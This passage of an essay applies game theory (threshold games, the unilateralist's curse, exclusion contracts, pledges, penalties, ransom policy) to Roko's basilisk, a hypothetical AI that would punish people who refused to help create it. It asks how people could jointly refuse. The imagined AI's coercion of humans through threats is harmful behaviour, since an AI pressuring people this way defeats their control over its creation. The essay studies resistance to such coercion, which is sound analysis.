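| | Damage adds up, *r* = 0.75 | Damage happens once, *r* = 1.5 |
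|---|---|---|
| **Both go ahead** | −0.5 each | −0.5 each |
| **Only one goes ahead** | 0.25 for that player, −0.75 for the other | −0.5 for that player, −1.5 for the other |
| **Neither goes ahead** | 0 each | 0 each |

If the damage adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the damage happens only once, going ahead is better for a player only if the other player does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, although each could catch a hare alone.

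In the version where damage adds up, the result also depends on the size of *r*. When *r* is 0.25, both players gain if both go ahead, and when it is 1.5, going ahead is a mistake whatever the other player does. With 100 players, any *r* between 0.01 and 1 produces a dilemma, so a dilemma can arise even when each builder does only a little damage to everyone.

Conitzer thinks his own case probably lies between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. It is closer to the stag hunt because the punishing AI is a single machine that either exists or doesn't. It would be more like the prisoner's dilemma if every extra helper made the AI more likely to exist or more harmful.

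### When one builder is enough

Suppose *k* is one and the AI offers no reward. Selfish people can still all refuse, since a lone builder would lose *c* and gain nothing. But they would have to trust one another almost completely. If *L* is 20, helping is in a person's interest once they think each of the other 99 has more than about a 1 in 1,900 chance of building the AI.

Unselfish people can fail as well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge separately whether a project would do more good than harm. Their judgements contain random errors but are not biased towards optimism. Because any one of them can carry out the project, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and harmful projects go ahead too often. Bostrom and his coauthors call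 this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, a project has a true value *V*, and each person estimates it with an error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 97% for 20.

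One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm and to provide some hunting. Many others could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Roko's AI could be a project of this kind. An altruist has to weigh the lives it would save against the suffering of refusers, and she may get the answer wrong. The curse is weaker when a project is so bad that few people would mistake it for a good one. If *V* is −3, only about one person in 740 makes the mistake, so the chance that the project goes ahead is 13% with 100 people and 74% with 1,000.

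A threshold above one doesn't always stop a bad project. If *V* is −1 and the project needs ten of 100 people, it still goes ahead about 97% of the time, because on average 16 of them think it is a good idea. If it needs 30, it hardly ever goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse situation, in which a project needs everyone's help, so any one person can stop it. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. In such cases, the person most pessimistic about the project decides whether it goes ahead, and good projects fail too often. If the punishing AI needed everyone's help, this bias would be reassuring because it would make the AI less likely to be built.

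The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against the majority have often done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection matters when deciding how much independent action to allow in general, but it is no reason to want a lone builder to succeed with a project that is assumed to be harmful.

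### Playing people off against one another

Economists have studied how one party can profit from a group's failure to coordinate. In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley consider a monopolist who asks its customers to sign agreements not to buy from anyone else. There are 100 customers, and a competitor needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs, so it won't enter the market once 86 have signed. The customers would all be better off if they all refused, because competition would lower prices. But a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too. As in the threshold game, everyone gives in in one equilibrium, and nobody does in another.

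The punishing AI puts more pressure on a lone refuser than the monopolist does. If everyone else has signed, a customer who refuses pays the same high price as the rest, but the AI punishes only those who refuse.

The monopolist may do even better by approaching customers one at a time, in public. In another example, it needs 90 signatures from 100 customers. Keeping the competitor out would earn it 10 from each customer, or 1,000 in total, and would cost each customer 14. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, which is more than it would earn.

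But suppose 70 customers have already signed. The monopolist needs 20 of the remaining 30, and it would be willing to pay each of those 20 customers 14, because that costs 280 and it would earn 300 from all 30. The next customers it approaches know that if they refuse, it can buy the signatures of those after them, so they sign for nothing. Once it is clear that the monopolist will succeed even if some people hold out, the first 70 have no reason to demand payment either.

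The threshold game also changes when people decide one at a time and in public. If nobody offers to pay them, nobody helps. Suppose the AI needs ten helpers and nine people have already helped. The next person knows that helping would create the AI, and that if she refuses, everyone after her will face the same choice and refuse too. She therefore refuses, and there is never a tenth helper. The ninth helper can foresee this and would be making a sacrifice for nothing, as would the eighth, and so on back to the first.

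Human organisers with some money could reverse this result. Suppose everyone knows that the organisers would pay up to ten people slightly more than 1 each. If too few people help out of fear, the organisers will buy the help they still need. Someone who refuses early therefore can't prevent the AI, and she does better to help for nothing than to lose 20. The organisers might never have to spend the money, but people would also have to believe that the organisers would leave the punishment in the AI's design.

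*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general model of one party contracting with many people whose choices affect one another. When the contracts are public, the outcome can be bad for the group because each contract changes how well people do if they refuse one. In the threshold game, each person who agrees to help makes refusing more dangerous for the others.

Perfect coordination may not be enough to protect such a group. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) assumes that people never fail to coordinate and that a person without a contract does better when more of the others are also without one. If the party offering contracts can approach each person only once, it first makes good offers to several people at the same time. Their acceptance leaves the rest with worse alternatives, so it can then approach them one after another with much poorer offers.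 If it can return to the same people repeatedly, they may be able to hold out for a while, but they all give in eventually.

An AI that does not exist yet can't approach people one at a time, pay the first few, or show the others how many have already agreed. It has only a single threat, the same for everyone, which people have to work out for themselves. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports an experiment in which buyers could communicate with one another. Sellers who could make different offers to different buyers were more likely to shut out a competitor than sellers who had to treat all buyers alike. The AI resembles the second kind of seller, except that it can't make its offer directly.

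Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) later stressed that such contracts succeed only "under certain limited conditions" and are normally too expensive to be worthwhile. The people building a punishing AI could try these methods, but they would need money and a threat that people believed.

### Which equilibrium people would reach

The threshold game has two equilibria, and nothing so far determines which one people will reach. The theory of global games suggests an answer. It models players who are slightly unsure about some feature of their situation and who each have slightly different private information about it. According to *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), such a game often has only one equilibrium when each player has more reason to act the more the others do.

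Suppose people are slightly unsure how many helpers the AI needs. Whatever they expect others to do, people will refuse if their information suggests that the AI is impossible to build, and help if it suggests that the AI will exist without any further help. Someone with slightly less alarming information than these helpers knows that many others have probably seen something more alarming and will help, so she helps too. The same reasoning applies to the next person, whose information is slightly less alarming again. Refusal spreads in the same way from the least alarmed people, which leaves a single threshold: people with more alarming information help, and the rest refuse.

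Carlsson and van Damme proved this for two players in 1993. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the equilibrium that survives is roughly the one in which each player makes the best choice given a belief that the other is equally likely to help or refuse. With more players, each treats every possible number of other helpers as equally likely.

In the example with 100 people, the number of other helpers can be anything from 0 to 99. If *k* is 10, the AI is built in 90 of these 100 cases. With *L* at 20, a person who considers all the cases equally likely expects to lose 18 by refusing and 1 by helping, so she helps. Refusing is better only if the AI needs more than 95 of the 100 people. The theory therefore selects the equilibrium that everyone likes less, and a larger punishment makes that selection more likely.

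*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* says that experiments strongly support this way of choosing between equilibria, but whether it applies to the punishing AI is much more doubtful. The chain of reasoning that leads people to help has to start with someone who thinks the AI will exist even if no frightened person helps. If everyone is certain that it won't exist without that help, refusing together remains an equilibrium however large *L* is. The result also assumes that each person's private information is quite accurate, but nobody has accurate information about how many people it would take to build such a machine.

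Public information can also change the result. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge the criticism that information everyone shares can help people coordinate and bring back several equilibria. People who know the basilisk story can also see that no well-known project is trying to build the AI. As long as each expects the others to draw the same conclusion from this, they can all keep refusing.

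## How a group could hold to a joint refusal

In the threshold game, building the punishing AI takes at least *k* helpers out of *N* people, so it can't be built if *N* − *k* + 1 of them refuse whatever happens. With 100 people and a threshold of ten, 91 firm refusers are enough, because only nine possible helpers remain. Nobody then has a selfish reason to help, however severe the threatened punishment.

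A smaller number of firm refusers can be enough to change what everyone else should do. In the earlier example, a helper loses 1 either way and a refuser loses 20 if the AI exists, so an undecided person should help only if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that ten others will help. Suppose she knows how many people have firmly refused, and thinks that each of the other undecided people has the same chance of helping, independently of the rest. The table shows how many firm refusers are needed to keep the chance of ten other helpers below 5%.

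| Chance that each undecided person helps | Firm refusers needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 7% | 20 |
| 10% | 43 |
| 20% | 70 |
| 50% | 86 |
| 100% | 90 |

In the last row, only nine other people will help, so she would create the AI herself by joining them.

Once refusing is the better choice for one undecided person, it is also the better choice for every other undecided person who thinks as she does. Each of them can then lower her estimate of how likely the others are to help build the AI, and feel even safer refusing. When people are only mildly afraid, 20 refusers whom everyone trusts could be enough to persuade the rest. A worse threat requires more firm refusers, and if a refuser would lose 2,000, the number in the 7% row rises from 20 to 58.

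People also have to notice that they can choose as a group. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko argues that the basilisk hides this choice by treating the future as fixed, so that each person can only react to it. He says the same of AI companies, whose employees warn that AI might kill everyone and, with few exceptions, go on building it. In his view, they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and discuss only how to build it. An employee could reply that rivals may build it anyway. If enough people elsewhere are determined to go ahead, one company's refusal prevents nothing. But every company can say this about the others, and if each goes ahead only because it expects the rest to, they could all stop together. Burneko gives no evidence about whether companies are determined to go ahead or would stop if the others did, and his account of the employees'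 motives is largely guesswork.

### Promises to refuse

The simplest thing people can do is tell one another that they will refuse. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because they don't change anyone's payoffs. They can still work in this game, since refusing is already the best choice for anyone who believes them. If all 100 people promise to refuse, and any who break their word do so independently, a person should refuse as long as she thinks each of the others is at least 94.4% likely to keep the promise. If a refuser would lose 2,000, the threshold is about 97.2%. A shared panic is more dangerous than independent failures, because it could lead many people to break their promises at once.

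The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises like these can be worthless even when everyone would gain by keeping them. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 8. A player who has decided not to cooperate still wants the other to do so, because she will then get 8 instead of 7. She will therefore promise to cooperate whatever she intends, so her promise carries no information.

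Whether this applies to the punishing AI depends on how it treats its helpers. If it always spares them but doesn't reward them, someone who secretly plans to help loses 1 whether or not the AI comes to exist. She gains nothing by persuading others to refuse, so she has no motive to lie. If the AI rewards its helpers, she wants it to exist and would rather urge others to help, so a promise to refuse is good evidence that the person making it intends to refuse.

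Aumann's doubt is justified if the AI might hurt helpers too, as in Roko's version, where half of the donors might not have given enough. A frightened person might then help as a precaution while hoping the project fails. She would want everyone else to refuse, and would encourage them by promising to refuse too.

In laboratory experiments, promises affect people more than the theory of selfish players predicts. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, used a game based on the political scientist Barry Weingast's model of a ruler who divides his subjects. A leader can take wealth from either or both of two people. Each person he takes from loses 6, but he gains only 3 and the rest is lost. If he takes from only one person, he can pass 1 of the 3 to the other as a bribe. The attempt fails only if both people resist, and resisting lowers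 a person's payoff whether or not it succeeds. In a single round, a selfish person who gets the bribe will never resist, so her promise to resist should have no effect.

In this experiment, 378 people played the game repeatedly, most of them for about 50 rounds. Cason and Mui compared them with 144 people from an earlier study whose groups changed every round. In some sessions, the two subjects could exchange private messages after the leader's move, saying only whether they intended to resist.

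When groups changed every round, leaders took wealth in 92.5% of the later rounds without messages and 75.3% with them. When the same three people stayed together throughout, the rate was 67.4% without messages and below 45% with them. If both subjects said they would resist, both did so between 48% and 70% of the time, depending on the version of the game. If the subject who got the bribe did not say they would resist, both resisted at most 4% of the time. The most important promise was that of the person with the most to gain by giving in. Among people facing the punishing AI, that might be an engineer whom the project badly needs and would pay well.

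Leaders seldom tried to take wealth from both people at once. When they did in the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated 69% of the attempts. The AI's single threat to everybody is more like these attempts than like a bribe to one person, so it should be easier to resist.

However, only two people had to coordinate in the experiment, compared with 91 in the threshold game. In a later experiment by Cason and Mui, each player was a group instead of an individual. Resistance was as common as before and communication still helped, but again only two parties had to agree. In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016) let members of small groups either steal from one another or protect their wealth together at low cost. When they could write to one another freely, most of them devoted far less to theft.

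### When one defector is enough

Large groups do much worse when one person can spoil the result for everyone. In the classic experiment, from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), each player in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Earnings depended on a player's own number and on the lowest number in the group. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned $0.10.

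The players learned the lowest number after each of ten rounds. In every large group it fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs ended up choosing 7. The large groups failed even though they understood the game. As Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, the players were uncertain only about what the others would choose.

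That uncertainty grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays better on average if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. A player in a pair therefore needs to be only 50% sure of her partner, but in a group of 15 she needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14.

The punishing AI creates the same problem if one builder is enough to make it. If it takes ten, the refusal still works with nine defectors. In van Huyck's game, if each of the 14 other players has a 5% chance of choosing 1, there is a 51% chance that at least one does. In the threshold game with 100 people, if each of the others has a 5% chance of helping, there is only a 2.7% chance that at least ten do.

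A group may therefore gain more by raising the threshold than by making firmer promises. It could, for example, divide the essential knowledge among more people, so that a few can't build the AI alone. If each person has a 7% chance of helping, raising the threshold from 10 to 15 cuts the chance that enough others help from about 15% to 0.4%.

### Pledges that take effect together

With a conditional pledge, nobody has to commit before knowing that enough others will. Each person signs a promise to refuse that becomes binding only when 91 people have signed. If fewer than 90 others sign, the promise doesn't bind her. If exactly 90 others sign, her signature prevents the AI, and if more than 90 do, the AI can't be built anyway. As long as signers keep their word, a selfish person never loses by signing. Some American states have made an agreement of this form for presidential elections, promising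 to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states that have joined hold a majority of all electoral votes.

Someone has to enforce the pledge. This is easier than enforcing most agreements, because a signer who trusts the others already prefers to refuse. With 91 signers, one breach is enough for the AI to be built if all nine non-signers help. With 95, the group can tolerate four breaches. But if ten people want to build the AI for reasons of their own, they won't sign, and the pledge will never take effect.

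A failed pledge could also leave a list of people who meant to refuse. The leaders in Cason and Mui's experiment often took revenge on those who resisted. In some sessions, the experimenters reassigned the two subjects' labels every round, so the leader couldn't tell which one had turned down the bribe and resisted, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. In an earlier version of the experiment, leaders who could read the subjects' messages used them to choose their victims.

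A trusted person could keep the signatures secret until there were enough of them. This would protect signers from the people trying to build the AI, but perhaps not from the AI itself, which might use other records to work out who had refused.

### Penalties and monitoring

A government could punish people for helping. Let *P* be the chance that at least ten others help, *m* the chance that the authorities catch a helper, and *F* the penalty. Helping then pays only if

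*PL* > *c* + *mF*.

If *c* is 1 and *L* is 20, then without a penalty, helping becomes the better choice once the chance of ten other helpers exceeds 5%. An expected penalty (*mF*) of 4 raises that threshold to 25%. If the expected penalty is 19 or more, helping is never the better choice, even for someone who is certain that the AI will exist. If the authorities catch only half of all helpers, the penalty itself has to be at least 38 for the expected penalty to reach 19.

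No decent legal system could threaten helpers with anything as bad as torture. If *L* is 2,000, an expected penalty of 4 raises the tipping point only from 0.05% to 0.25%. Courts would also have to penalize helpers before the AI is built, because a machine powerful enough to punish refusers could presumably protect its helpers from the courts. And the penalties wouldn't deter helpers in countries that don't impose them.

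Harsh penalties for minor offences can encourage more serious ones. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied kidnappings in Italy from 1960 to 2012. After Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, more hostages died, because a kidnapper already facing a severe sentence risked less additional punishment by committing murder. The trend reversed when Italy later increased the penalty for murder. If a small donation to the AI project were punished almost as severely as building the AI, a frightened donor would have little reason to stop at donating.

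Monitoring makes it more likely that the authorities will catch helpers. It also reveals how many there are. If inspectors can show that only two people are helping, everyone else has good reason to refuse. If they find 12, they have shown the other 88 that the AI is coming, and selfish people will rush to join. A group that starts monitoring early is more likely to find few helpers. It also needs some way of stopping the helpers it finds, because otherwise finding many will only frighten more people into helping.

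### Support for people who refuse

Members of a group can also share the losses of those punished for refusing, as unions do when they pay striking workers from a common fund. If such a fund could cover three-quarters of what a refuser loses to the AI, *L* would fall from 20 to 5, and the tipping point would rise from 5% to 20%.

A fund like this would probably fail just when people needed it. Insurance works when only a few members have losses at the same time. If ten people help and the AI punishes the other 90, those 90 lose 1,800 in total, and the fund would have to pay out 1,350 at once. The AI might also control the money by then, and money would do little to help someone being tortured.

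The fund would be more useful before the AI exists. An engineer who turns down a well-paid job on the project gives up the salary immediately, whatever happens later. If the others replace part of that salary, they weaken a reason for helping that has nothing to do with the threat. They would have to pay enough people to keep the number of helpers below ten, and work out who had really turned down a job.

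### People who refuse first

Many people will refuse openly only after others have done so. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can then depend on one person. He imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One will start alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so the whole crowd ends up rioting. But if the person who was waiting for one rioter now waits for two, only the first person riots.

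A public refusal can spread or stall in the same way. Surveys of average opinion wouldn't show which is more likely, because that depends on whether the chain has gaps. Someone who refuses earlier than she otherwise would might fill a gap and bring in dozens of others.

She takes a risk by doing so, because a firm refuser can't change sides if the others panic. In nine of Cason and Mui's eight-round games, the leader mostly kept taking wealth and only the person with the bribe had resisted in the first round. The leader made her the next victim in eight of those games. In another 30 games, the leader tried to take wealth but later gave up. The person with the bribe had resisted at some point in 26 of them. People who resisted early often became victims, but leaders seldom gave up unless someone had resisted.

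The economist Timur Kuran explained the sudden revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe by arguing that many citizens who disliked their governments had pretended to support them. Each person saw the others' apparent support and overestimated how popular the governments were. Once some people protested openly, others learned that they were not alone, and governments that had looked secure fell within weeks.

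LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk may have hidden opinions in this way. Members who thought the argument was worthless couldn't say so on the forum, and some outsiders took the ban as a sign that members believed it. But people can also hide their fear. If many of those who laugh at the threat are secretly worried, an honest discussion could reveal that more people are likely to help build the AI than anyone had thought.

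### What ransom policy shows

Ransom payments are a comparable case in which the threats are real. A family that pays may get a relative back, but the money also makes kidnapping profitable, so all families would be safer if none ever paid.

In 1991 Italy passed a law to make families refuse to pay ransoms. According to The Irish Times' *The ransom option*, it freezes all the assets of a kidnapped person and their family, and makes it a crime to try to negotiate with the kidnappers. The freeze is stronger than a penalty because it takes away the family's means of paying. Official figures show 631 kidnapping victims from 1969 to 1991, or about 29 a year. From 1991 until the article appeared in the late 1990s there were 38, or about six a year.

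The law doesn't fully explain this decline, because kidnappings in Italy had been falling since the late 1970s and policing changed over the same period. Families also found ways round the law. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that the kidnappers of the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini held him for 237 days, cut off part of both his ears and still collected five billion lire. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warns that it may affect how many hostages die.

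Governments face the same choice when terrorists take their citizens hostage. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. It estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler described paying as "trading one for one", because each hostage a government buys back leads to about one more kidnapping.

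Brian Jenkins, who has studied kidnapping at the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, doubts that refusal deters kidnappers. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), he counts 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The United States and Britain have the clearest policies of refusing, yet their citizens have the highest counts. Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may want something else, such as publicity. He thinks kidnapping declines mainly when the police catch the kidnappers and destroy their organisations. He says bans on ransom payments in Italy and Colombia had "little apparent effect".

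His totals are weak evidence against Brandt's estimates because, as he acknowledges, they don't allow for how many Americans and Britons live and travel in dangerous places. Sandler thinks there would have been even more American victims if the United States had paid. But Jenkins is right that about eight American victims a year is too few to support confident conclusions. Countries that make concessions may also differ from those that don't in ways that are hard to measure.

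Jenkins also describes how kidnappers can get around a refusal. When Argentina's government would not give in to guerrillas in the 1970s, the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

The same worry applies to bans on paying ransoms for computer data. In 2023 about 40 governments declared that their central governments should not pay ransomware gangs, and North Carolina and Florida already prohibit their public bodies from paying. Britain now plans a wider ban, which would cover hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (3 December 2026). The government intends to put the ban into a National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware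 Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government has not given a timetable or explained how it would enforce the ban.

Other private companies could still pay, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, but medium-sized and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours. The government thinks banning payments by all companies would be disproportionate. Critics expect gangs to turn to those that can still pay.

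Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes an early 2025 workshop where some of the 38 participants doubted that a British ban would reduce attacks much. Most attackers take whatever opportunity they find, and British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. More victims are refusing to pay even without a general ban. Fewer than 30% paid in 2025, the lowest share on record, but the gangs still collected about $820 million. If each attack costs little, a gang can profit even when most of its victims refuse.

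Kidnappers and ransomware gangs already exist, so if victims stop paying, the criminals can notice and either give up or look for other victims. Refusing now can't teach the punishing AI that threats don't work, because it doesn't exist yet. Only the people who might build it could learn from the refusals.

Refusers of the AI also have a large advantage over a hostage's family. The kidnappers already hold a relative when the family has to decide, and they will still exist if it refuses. A successful joint refusal of the AI prevents the threatener from existing, and the refusers lose nothing. A partial ban is weak in both cases. If 91 people refuse but the project can recruit outside the original 100, its organisers can look for helpers elsewhere, just as the guerrillas turned to company executives.

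### Why partly selfish people might pay together

Monitoring, enforcement and support for refusers all cost money. Each person wants these measures but would prefer that others pay for them, so even a group that finds it easy to refuse may struggle to fund what keeps it united.

*Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, explains why people who care only a little about others might still agree to contribute to a shared good. Forethought uses "moral public good" to mean something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can use for something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or for something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the private use of a galaxy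 a thousand times as much as the shared use. Acting alone, they all choose the private use. If they all agree to choose the shared use, each person gets a million galaxies put to a use she values a thousandth as much, so by her own standards she is a thousand times better off.

The same arithmetic applies to protecting refusers. Suppose a million people each care about a stranger's loss a thousandth as much as about their own, and every dollar spent on monitoring prevents a dollar of expected harm to strangers. Nobody would spend a dollar alone, because the benefit would be worth only a tenth of a cent to the spender. But if everyone spends a dollar, they prevent a million dollars of expected harm, which is worth $1,000 to each of them. Paying together is worthwhile for each contributor if there are more than 1,000 of them.

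The agreement still has a free-rider problem. Forethought had hoped to solve it with voluntary contracts but found this surprisingly hard. Governments have usually paid for public goods through taxes, which don't depend on each person's consent. Using taxes here would require a government that takes the threat seriously and voters who prefer spending money on this threat to spending it on more familiar dangers.

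The gains also depend on people's preferences. Forethought's example assumes that twice as much of a good is always worth twice as much, but Forethought acknowledges that people today often behave as if they set aside a fixed share of their money for each purpose. Such people wouldn't spend more on a shared aim just because each dollar achieved more. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which people did not contribute more when the return on contributions doubled. The benefit per dollar of monitoring may also fall, because once monitoring has stopped the project, more money achieves nothing.

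Forethought also considers cooperation without a contract, among people who make similar decisions. If someone takes her own choice as evidence of what many similar people will choose, she can't expect them to pay while she keeps her money. In the threshold game, someone who thought everyone would choose as she did would expect everyone to lose 1 if she paid and no one to lose anything if she refused, so she would refuse. Real people are less alike than this reasoning requires. In the Zurich experiment, a student who expected all the others to choose as she did would often have been wrong.
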